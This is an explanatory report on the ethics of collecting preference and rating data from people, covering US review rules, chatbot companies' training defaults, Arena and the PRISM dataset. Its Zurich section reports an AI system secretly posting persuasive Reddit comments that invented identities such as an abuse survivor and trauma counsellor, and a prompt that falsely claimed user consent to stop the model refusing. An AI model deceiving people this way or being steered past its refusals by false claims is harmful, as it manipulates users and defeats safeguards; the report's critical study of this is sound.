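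A larger limitation is that neither change would apply to companies. A company can collect ratings with private money and release them with codes in place of names, and university researchers can then study the raters. None of this would require review, even under the new wording. A reform of the Common Rule would therefore affect only a small share of raters. It may still be worth having for academic datasets, since most low-risk projects could qualify for an exemption and a board ought to review the rest.

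### What published papers report

From 2015 to 2020, three leading language-processing conferences published 703 papers that used crowdsourcing. Shmueli and colleagues found that only 14 of them, or 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

The other 98% did not necessarily break the rules. Some studies collected information only from raters rather than about them, others presumably came from companies or countries outside the Common Rule, and some researchers may have had approval without mentioning it. Readers cannot tell these cases apart because the papers don't mention review. Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers in human–computer interaction, a neighbouring field, commonly seek review before collecting data from raters, so the low figure in language processing may partly reflect habit.

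Conferences can require more than the law does. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, covers direct interaction between participants and either researchers or a technical system, whether or not the resulting information is about the participants. Authors must follow their institution's review process or, if there is none, an informal equivalent such as an internal ethics review. Raters must also receive at least the minimum wage. These requirements apply to papers from companies as well as universities, so the code is broader than the Common Rule in this respect.

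The code is weaker than it looks because it refers authors to their own institutions, whose rules conflict. An informal review by colleagues may also lack the outside member that the Common Rule requires. A review by the vendor that supplies the raters would be even less independent, since the vendor earns money only if the work goes ahead.

Authors also complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, they state whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether they disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. "Not applicable" is meant for papers that involve neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. Authors who paid crowdworkers to compare answers should therefore not choose it, even if they have good reason to think that these workers were not human subjects. They should explain why they did not need approval, so that reviewers can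 judge the reasoning.

### Europe, and American plans for 2026

A related question under European data protection law is whether information relates to an identifiable person. The European Union's highest court has interpreted this broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, it held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, and accepted that they were also information relating to the examiner. A rater who scores chatbot answers is in much the same position as that examiner, so her scores are probably her personal data as long as the company can link them to her.

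The GDPR also applies to companies regardless of who funds them, but it regulates how they handle data and does not require an ethics committee to approve a rating project before it starts. Britain has kept similar data protection law since leaving the EU. Its universities and research funders generally require ethics review of studies with human participants, but for most social research this is a matter of policy, and no single law like the Common Rule requires it.

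The 2018 version of the Common Rule was still in force in 2026. Kaushik and colleagues had asked the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of HHS that oversees the rule, to explain what makes information "about" someone. HHS's *Revised Common Rule Resources* lists the office's 2024 workshop on human research with AI among its educational events, but a workshop does not change what review boards must do.

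HHS is considering changes to its rules on human subjects research that would clarify terms, widen exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to approve minor changes to a study, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight among those at the proposal stage. HHS had not published the rule's text by late September, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026). Gill, who strongly opposes the plan, reports that HHS also wants to change the definition of undue influence.

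Clearer terms could settle the dispute over whether researchers collect information "about" raters or only "from" them. Wider exemptions could make it matter less whether raters count as human subjects, because more of those who do might have no board reviewing how researchers treat them. A new definition of undue influence could affect how boards judge payments to people who badly need the money.

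## The University of Zurich's undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee's advice protects people only if researchers follow it. In April 2024, a University of Zurich ethics committee advised a research team to obey the rules of the website it planned to study and to tell participants as much as possible. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum that bans undisclosed AI.

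Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, she can award its author a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive their system was, so every poster who read one of its comments was unknowingly acting as a rater.

### How the system produced its comments

The team has remained anonymous, but its draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software first removed posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation that another AI model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" version, the team further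 trained a GPT-4o model on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies. An AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

The researchers therefore used deltas both to select training data and to measure success. The method was simpler than RLHF because the model learned to imitate replies that had won approval, without a reward model to predict approval of new ones. But the members who had written and rewarded those comments were, without having been asked, helping to train a system to persuade people like them.

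404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for guessing users' personal traits. The researchers told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and memories of a first job. They also told it, falsely, that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably included this claim to stop the model from refusing.

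### The invented identities

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the experiment's comments, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions. They used an AI model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity or experience in the first person. Some of these claims were mundane, such as working in technology.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment in which an account posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. A second account wrote "as a Black man" in criticizing the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit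 draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

These identities were a more serious deception than hiding the use of AI. Readers can judge an argument about teachers' pay without knowing who wrote it, but a claim to have seen something first-hand at a shelter is evidence only if the writer has worked at one, which readers of an anonymous forum can't check. The archive does not record which version wrote each comment, so it is unclear whether the system invented biographies to match the posters' guessed traits.

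### What the persuasion rates show

The draft reports results for 478 posts. It compares them with the rate at which people's direct replies to posts won deltas.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized version | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic version | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Version trained on delta-winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

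The three AI versions can be compared fairly reliably because the team assigned posts to them at random. Personal profiles added only 1.2 points, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with about 160 posts per version. The most intrusive part of the experiment therefore brought no measurable gain. Training on successful comments seems to have made the system less persuasive, perhaps because it learned to write more like the forum's members.

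The comparison with people is much weaker. The baseline pools human comments from the whole forum, so posts that attract many comments count for more, while the AI accounts left about one comment per post. Suppose one post draws 10 comments and another 190, and each poster awards one delta. The human success rate is 2 in 200, or 1%. But someone of average skill who left one comment under each post would have a 10% chance on the first and a 0.5% chance on the second, for an average of about 5.3%. This difference in counting would favor the AI accounts even if they were no more persuasive than the average commenter. The researchers checked that their results held after allowing for topic, readability and how quickly a comment appeared, but they reported no adjustment in the draft for the number of competing comments.

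The team also commented on 1,061 posts but discarded 583 of them because the posts were later deleted. If posters who did not change their minds were more likely to delete their posts or have moderators remove them, discarding those posts would raise the success rate. The draft does not specify whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a larger total of 1,783 AI comments, which received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. This is nearly three times the human baseline but less than half the draft's rate for the two best versions.

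A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. Members may award one for a single good point, and nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the study for not controlling for the forum's reward system, or for trolls and other bots among the posters. The AI comments probably won deltas more often than the average human comment, but these figures don't establish the draft's claim that the system was three to six times as persuasive as people.

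The draft also suggests that AI accounts could blend into online communities, because no user raised the alarm. But Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

### What the university approved, and what followed

Binding ethics review in Switzerland mainly covers research on disease and the human body. The ethics committee of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty reviews the faculty's other studies. This study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, and the only one that used AI accounts. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants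 as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university says such recommendations are not legally binding. In their draft, the researchers state only that the committee approved the study.

According to a statement by the moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, the committee had authorized arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling of users.

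The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication. It replied that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts the researchers had used and announced "formal legal demands", and within days the researchers decided not to publish.

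Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later distanced itself from the study, saying that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. That account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. It also left Zurich's data protection commissioner unsure whether to investigate the university or individuals, and she had not opened a formal inquiry at the time of the report.

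The University of Zurich had promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments. The ethics committee's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), does not require such coordination. It does require researchers who deceive people to explain the deception immediately after collecting the data, and those who collect data covertly to obtain written consent afterwards.

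The guide also lets researchers register several studies together and change the details later. They need to apply again only if a change switches an answer on the committee's checklist from "no" to "yes", and they are responsible for noticing this. A team that moved from general arguments to ones based on personal profiles could easily decide that nothing important had changed.

### Whether the researchers' defence succeeds

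The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologized, but at first defended the study. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the test unfeasible and that the danger of AI persuasion was serious enough to justify the study. They also said that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that the forum's members had asked for arguments against their own views.

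Research ethics allows studies without prior consent in some circumstances. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says that the risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the lack of consent. She also thinks researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did it, and let them withdraw their data. In her view, a study inside a community also needs permission from the people in charge of it, as a study in a school does. American rules on waiving consent are similar but do not mention permission from a community.

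#### Minimal risk

The case for low risk is that members of the forum argue every day with strangers who may be lying about themselves. Most of the AI's comments were probably no more upsetting than what people wrote. But Hurst thinks pretending to be a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. Someone who had been abused might have shared her own story in reply to the AI when it posed as a survivor.

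The researchers' checks did not prevent the use of false identities. The team posted 1,783 comments over four months, or about 15 a day. That is few enough to read carefully, so the team presumably saw the false identities and found them acceptable. The researchers also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

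The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. This harm is hard to measure, and a committee that considers only the risk to each participant could miss it. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines include consultation with communities and a ban on impersonating identities in such forums.

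#### Other methods

The researchers were probably right that disclosure would have changed how people responded. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), a team posted fact-checking comments on YouTube from an account whose profile said it was an AI. YouTube removed many of the first comments, perhaps as spam, and one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. Other users debated with the account, and some seemed to agree with it.

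But other methods could answer much of what the Zurich team wanted to know:

- **Archived discussions.** OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an archive with 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, all written before 2016 and therefore free of chatbot text.
- **Debates with volunteers.** In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received participants' personal details. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those details beat human opponents 64.4% of the time.
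- **Large survey experiments.** *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports tests of 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while personalization mattered less.
- **Follow-up.** *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes experiments on real votes in which about a third of the effect remained a month later. Counting deltas could not have revealed this.

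The survey experiments also cover profiling, the part of the Zurich study that most needed justification. Argyle (2025) likewise found that customized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The GPT-4 debates suggest that personal details can help, so the question isn't fully settled, but researchers can evidently study it with consenting participants.

Volunteers know they are in a study, however, and may think harder or be more polite than they would at home. None of these methods fully removes that limitation. A better design might have been to ask forum members in advance whether researchers could show them unlabelled AI comments at some point over the next few months. Those who agreed would not know which comments came from the AI, and the system could reply only to them. Other members would still read the comments, so the moderators would have to agree too. The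 volunteers might differ from the rest of the forum, but the researchers could have measured some of those differences.

The moderators might well have refused, but they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and they pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. Even if the Zurich team expected a refusal, other methods would still have been possible. A refusal would only have meant that the people responsible for the forum did not want this experiment there.

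#### Worthwhile knowledge and debriefing

The threat was worth studying, but its seriousness doesn't justify an experiment that measures it badly. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and added that bad science is bad ethics. The study's best evidence came from comparing its own AI versions with one another. Its headline comparison with people was unreliable, and the forum's members bore the risks of both comparisons.

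The debriefing was late and incomplete. Forty days passed between the researchers' message to the moderators and the public announcement, and users who had argued with an AI account in November waited about five months for it. The moderators, not the researchers, made the announcement, in a general post that users who had left the forum could easily miss. In the draft, the researchers promised to disclose the experiment after it ended but did not mention letting users withdraw their data.

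The experiment therefore fails Hurst's conditions on permission and debriefing, and probably those on risk and alternatives. It also fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, at least where the system invented personal experiences, which members had not agreed to when they asked for arguments.

This doesn't rule out field experiments on AI persuasion. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly. Hurst said she might have approved the plan if it had included permission and a proper debriefing, because she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee today has less excuse for missing that risk, and could forbid the system to claim any personal history.

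### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known precedent is a study that Facebook researchers published with academic colleagues in 2014. To test whether emotions spread through the news feed, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

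No one had told these users about the study. Facebook pointed to the general data policy that users had accepted when they joined. Cornell University's review board decided that it did not need to review the Cornell researchers' work because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. According to Swissinfo, Facebook defended the experiment as important for understanding its service but admitted conducting it in the wrong way.

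Facebook's study affected far more people than the Zurich experiment but deceived them less. Every post in the feed was really from a friend, and users may have known that Facebook already chose which posts to show. The Zurich experiment used accounts that misrepresented who was speaking, on a forum whose rules prohibited this. However, the forum's members had invited others to change their minds, whereas Facebook tried to influence its users' moods without any such invitation.

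The change had a tiny effect on the average Facebook user, but if it had seriously upset even one user in 10,000, that would have been about 69 people. Facebook did not ask for consent, so people with depression who might have declined to take part had no chance to do so.

### When product testing is experimentation on people

Companies routinely run experiments of the same form. They give a random group of users a new version of a product, compare that group's behaviour with everyone else's, and keep whichever version does better. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 ChatGPT update on a small share of users was one such test. People rarely call these tests research on human subjects, although they can affect users in the same way.

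Defenders of such testing object that a company may change a product for everyone on a hunch, yet faces outrage if it first tests the change for harm on half its users. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls this inconsistency the "A/B illusion". It is a good argument for testing, since an untested change can hurt more people without anyone noticing, but only if the company could reasonably have given either version to everyone. The argument doesn't justify the Zurich experiment, because filling a forum with invented abuse survivors would be wrong whether or not anyone measured the results. It supports Facebook's experiment somewhat better, because any method of ranking posts will affect users' moods.

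Publication is a poor way to separate research from product testing, although it can matter under the Common Rule. A user whose feed becomes gloomier is no better off if the company doesn't publish the results. Outsiders learned of the Facebook experiment because its researchers published it, and companies will publish less if critics object only to published experiments.

It is better to distinguish experiments by what the experimenter is trying to change. A company that tests whether people can find the "save" button is measuring its product. If it tests which wording makes users sadder, more dependent or more likely to adopt an opinion, it is measuring a change in the users. Some cases are mixed, since a clearer explanation also changes what people believe. But when a test is meant to shift moods or opinions by means users would not expect, Hurst's conditions seem to apply to a company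 as much as to a university.

Asking everyone's permission for every change to a button would be pointless, and people would soon click "agree" without reading. For tests that try to influence people, a company could ask users once whether they are willing to take part, exclude those who decline, and tell participants afterwards what it tried. It could also have someone outside the product team review the plan and stop the test early if people seem to be suffering. That reviewer would need the power to stop the test, which the Zurich committee did not have.

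## Chats and votes of ordinary users as training data

Chatbot companies ask users for permission to train on their conversations, usually through a setting that is on by default. A conversation is preference data only if the user has judged a reply, but pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down often gives the company the surrounding conversation as well as the rating.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic adopted this practice fairly late. Loizos (2025) reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that the company had not previously trained on consumers' chats. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms that allowed it to do so unless the user declined. The terms covered its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

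According to techyes' *Anthropic user data consumers ai models training privacy*, a copy of a report by The Verge, existing users saw a pop-up window with a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. Below that, in smaller print, was a switch that allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats, and it was on by default. Users who clicked "Accept" without turning it off therefore agreed to the new terms and permitted training.

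Anthropic first gave users until 28 September to decide whether it could train on their chats, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could refuse and could change their choice later.

Users who allow training also agree to let Anthropic keep their chats for five years. For users who refuse, the period remains 30 days. The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats. Someone who adds a line to a year-old chat about her divorce may not realize that this brings the chat under the new terms.

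Anthropic also keeps feedback on Claude's replies for five years. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the privacy policy that took effect in January 2026, the company may train on conversations submitted as feedback or flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training.

The change did not affect business, government or education accounts, or developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API). Their data would presumably improve the models too. Anthropic probably exempted them because they can negotiate, or take their money elsewhere, more easily than one person with a free account can.

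### What other developers do

OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google does much the same with a setting called Keep Activity, which also controls whether chats appear in the user's history. The table compares their terms with Anthropic's, using Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as it stood in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
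|---|---|---|---|
| Storage if the user allows training | Five years | Saved chats stay until she deletes them | 18 months, unless she changes the period |
| Storage if she refuses | 30 days | Saved chats stay until she deletes them | 72 hours |
| What the company may train on if she refuses but rates a reply | The conversation she submits as feedback | The whole conversation | Her feedback and the last 24 hours of her chats |
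| Business accounts | Exempt | Exempt by default | Separate terms may apply |

A user who has refused training may not realize how much a thumbs-down sends to the company. Under Google's terms, if she asked about a rash in the morning and rated a recipe that evening, she may have sent both conversations and any files she uploaded. Google may keep this material for up to three years, but disconnects it from her account.

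Google also makes refusal less convenient. With Keep Activity off, Gemini can't connect to a user's Google Workspace, which includes email and documents. OpenAI lets people refuse and keep their chat history, but it makes an exception for a programme that gives approved users access to more sensitive cybersecurity work. OpenAI may train on those sessions regardless of the user's setting, to strengthen its safeguards.

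Meta offers most people less choice. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* reports that, as of June 2026, users in the European Union, Britain and Brazil could file an objection to training, while those in the United States had no general way to refuse. Since December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with its AI to choose content and advertisements in most regions (Meta, 2025). GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's newer assistant, has a separate setting for training on conversations. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, describes the emphasis on privacy in products like Muse as a major shift for the company.

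*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study, compares the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers. It concludes that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, that some keep the chats indefinitely, and that four appear to include children's chats in their training data. The study relies on what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do, and several of the policies omit basic information.

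### Chatbot Arena's unpaid voters

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became the company LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then learns which models they were. Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. According to its *FAQ*, Arena also collects prompts from people who chat with a single model and never vote.

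Developers use Arena to test models under code names before release. Under a policy dated April 2026, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on such a model, gives the developer the results privately and shares conversations to help improve the model. Visitors are therefore testing commercial products and helping to train them without pay.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit covering 2 million comparisons from Arena, reports that a handful of companies received disproportionate access to data. It also reports that an undisclosed policy let them test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. Arena replied that its rules for such testing had been in place since March 2024, and promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

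In September 2025 LMArena began selling detailed evaluations based on its visitors' feedback. It said at the time that it had more than 3 million users and 2 million votes a month. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competed "for the same dollar" as Scale AI and other companies that pay raters. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October.

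If people still cast 2 million votes a month, Arena's revenue comes to about $4 per vote. OpenAI's labellers in Kenya earned at most 48 cents per passage, even by Sama's account. But the $4 is revenue before costs, and it also pays for Arena's own analysis. Arena's $100 million a year is about $33 for each of its 3 million monthly users, who get free use of leading models, including some that nobody else can try yet. Scale AI has a similar voting site, also unpaid. One of its managers said that access to such models typically costs hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

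A regular visitor may therefore receive more than she gives, and she can stop at any time without losing income. This makes it hard to call the exchange exploitative just because the votes are unpaid. LMArena also argues that unpaid votes are better because they come from genuine interest, and that its voters include experts "you can’t hire through labeling firms". Paying for votes could attract people who click at random, and Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids buying or selling votes. But the company could share some of its revenue without paying per vote, for example by funding public research that its users choose.

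### Understanding and a real choice

The lack of payment would matter less if voters understood the arrangement, but many evidently don't. In an interview quoted by The Next Web, Angelopoulos said that many people don't realize the company earns money and still think of Arena as an open-source project. Arena's FAQ explains that the company sells evaluations to developers, but visitors can vote without opening it.

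Arena's FAQ and privacy policy are hard to reconcile. According to the FAQ, Arena removes identifying details from anything it shares publicly or with developers. The privacy policy, last updated in July 2026, allows Arena to publish data "including personal information" and to give developers users' prompts, votes and other personal information. Arena may remove what it can and use the broader wording to protect itself when its filters fail. Even so, a voter who relied on the FAQ would misunderstand what she had agreed to.

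Anthropic's window was clearer because it mentioned training on the same screen as the choice. Its weakness was that the switch was preset to on. Anthropic can't tell from the click whether a person who left it on had thought about it and agreed or just wanted to get back to work.

There seems to be no published figure for how many users change these settings or understand them. A company could easily find out by showing half of its new users a switch that starts on and the other half one that starts off. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second ended up allowing training, the default would account for the difference of 60 percentage points, and it would be misleading to describe the 80% as people who wanted to contribute. The company could also ask a sample of users a week later what they had chosen.

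A Claude user can refuse training without losing anything else, so she has a real choice once she notices it. Someone who needs Gemini to read her email is less free to refuse, and an American who uses Meta's AI generally has no choice except to stop using it. Arena's visitors are in a similar position, since they must accept its terms to use the site. That is easier to defend at Arena, because the site's purpose is comparing models and people have plenty of other places to chat.

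### The case for training on chats

Developers say real conversations make their models better. Anthropic says the data will improve coding, analysis and reasoning, and help it detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also cites accuracy and safety. The safety argument is fairly strong, because fraudsters don't volunteer for studies and a filter trained only on invented examples may block legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

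A default of "on" also gives developers a broader sample. If only enthusiasts agreed to share their chats, a model might improve mostly at what enthusiasts ask about. This justifies persuading more people to agree, but not relying on those who failed to notice the question. Anthropic was already requiring every existing user to make a decision by October, so it could have offered two equally prominent buttons, with neither selected in advance.

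Some people think it is fair to give their data in exchange for a free service. This may be true of free accounts, but it can't explain why the same default applies to people who pay for Claude Pro or ChatGPT Plus.

The companies also try to remove personal details before training. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information. Such tools are good at finding phone and card numbers, but they have more trouble recognizing when a story identifies someone. "My sister is the only midwife on our island and she has started drinking again" contains no name, yet anyone on the island would know whom it describes. The sister has not agreed to this use of her information, and she could not prevent it by changing the settings on her own account.

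People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts partly because it feels private. Google warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see, which is honest but hard to follow for someone who needs help with such a matter. A better default would exclude conversations about health, sex or crime from training unless the user agreed to share that conversation. Developers would lose some useful safety data, and classifiers would miss some sensitive chats, but protection of the most sensitive disclosures would depend less on a setting the user may have forgotten.

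The case that users consented is even weaker for children. OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account, but only if the accounts are linked. Arena's terms require users to be adults, but that doesn't stop a 14-year-old from using the site.

### Why deleting a chat does not remove it from a model

A user who changes her mind can delete the chat, and Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training. This protects her if training hasn't happened yet. After training, the company can delete its copy of the text, but the model doesn't store each conversation as a separate file that someone could erase.

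Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in response to each batch of text, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. For example, a model might have a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each chat. If Ann's chat has the value 8 and two later chats have the values 4 and 6, the number goes from 0 to 4, stays at 4, and ends at 5. Without Ann's chat, it would go from 0 to 2 and end at 4.

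Ann's chat originally moved the number by 4, but subtracting 4 from the final result gives the wrong answer, 1, because the later chats partly overwrote her influence and her chat changed their effects. The right correction is easy to work out in this tiny example, but a real model has billions of numbers that affect each other in complicated ways. The only generally reliable method is to train the model again without her chat, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

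A user's thumbs-up may help train a reward model that scores a second system's answers, and that system's output may then train a third. Retraining the reward model without that rating would not change the other two systems.

Engineers have methods that take less computation than retraining the whole model. They can train separate models on separate portions of the data and retrain only the one that included the deleted chat, though this may reduce quality. They can also adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a text, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. One chat among millions usually has a negligible effect, so many users may reasonably not care. But a model can sometimes memorize and repeat unusual text, such as a private address.

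Once Google's human reviewers have read a chat, the company may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity, because the chat is no longer connected to her account. Disconnecting it protects her privacy but also prevents Google from finding it when she wants it deleted.

Arena's users are the least able to withdraw their data. They grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to earn revenue from what they write, and nobody can recall a public dataset that others have copied. People who voted without an account may be unable to prove which data are theirs, and the company may then be unable to honour a deletion request.

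Developers could give users a useful right to withdraw by holding new chats for a period, such as 60 days, before training on them. If they reminded users of the training setting during that time, users could withdraw a conversation before a model was trained on it. The delay would do developers little harm, since the training chats would be only slightly older.

### Regulators and courts

The Stanford researchers point out that protection in the United States depends on a patchwork of state laws, with no general federal law. Regulators can still act against deception. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company it had accused of misleading users, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with their pictures. Deleting the models is the closest thing to full withdrawal after training, but it was a penalty for the company's conduct, and no individual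 user could have demanded it.

A California lawsuit described by PolitiFact accuses Google of giving Gemini access to private emails and attachments by default, when users previously had to allow it. The lawsuit challenges the same practice of changing a default and leaving users to find the setting that reverses it, though it concerns access to data rather than training as such.

European law does not treat a setting that is on by default as consent, so companies there often rely on the legal ground of legitimate interests, as Google does when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that this ground can cover AI training in some cases. It also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators may order a company to delete a model built on unlawfully used data. In May 2025 a court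 in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. That decision only partly supports training on chats, because people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write.

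## Preference data collected under research-ethics protections: the PRISM project

PRISM is a public dataset of preferences that academic researchers collected with ethics approval, informed consent and hourly pay. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey, and that most of them then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but the project is still a useful example of how to treat raters because the researchers published their consent form, recruitment figures and costs, which lets outsiders check what they did.

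### One participant's path through the study

The PRISM researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform where people take part in paid studies. They ran 33 separate studies, nearly all limited to a single country, because an open invitation would have attracted mostly British and American workers. The 65 people recruited in Chile, for example, had to be fluent in English, born in Chile and living there.

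The PRISM consent form stated that the study would take 55 to 65 minutes and that the models might produce biased, inaccurate or harmful language. It described the risk as equivalent to that of using ChatGPT, named the University of Oxford committee that had cleared the study, and gave addresses for complaints. Participants could decline to answer any demographic question, stop whenever they liked, and withdraw their data within 14 days of submitting it.

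In the survey, participants described their values, wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave, and gave their ethnicity and religion in their own words. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The model rated highest continued the conversation. The researchers didn't define a good answer, since they wanted participants' own opinions.

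The PRISM project paid participants £9 an hour. The study took 70 minutes on average, but the published cost estimate allows £9.90 per person, enough for 66 minutes. A participant who received that sum and took the average time would have earned about £8.49 an hour. British participants got the same rate, which was below the £10.42 minimum wage for most adult employees in Britain at the time. That minimum doesn't cover study participants, so the rate was lawful, but it was not generous for a project meant to set an example.

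Attackers twice disrupted the website, and some participants lost their places to replacements before they could return. The researchers treated these participants fairly, paying them too and keeping their data.

Before publishing the data, the team replaced participants' identities with codes and searched the text for personal details. The terms of use forbid trying to identify participants.

### Where the protections fell short

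Participants who stopped partway through a stage were not paid for that stage. Someone upset by a model's reply half an hour into the conversations could leave, but she would lose £4.50. The consent form said the conversations would be on "various topics" and didn't mention that some had to be controversial. This was a fairly small omission, because participants chose the subjects themselves and automatic moderation flagged only 0.6% of the text in the dataset.

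There is a larger gap between the consent form and the licence. The form told participants that the team would use their data for research and release it for future research. The terms of use also allow others to develop AI systems with the dataset, and the licence on participants' writing permits commercial use. Some participants might have been happy to help a university but not a company building a product.

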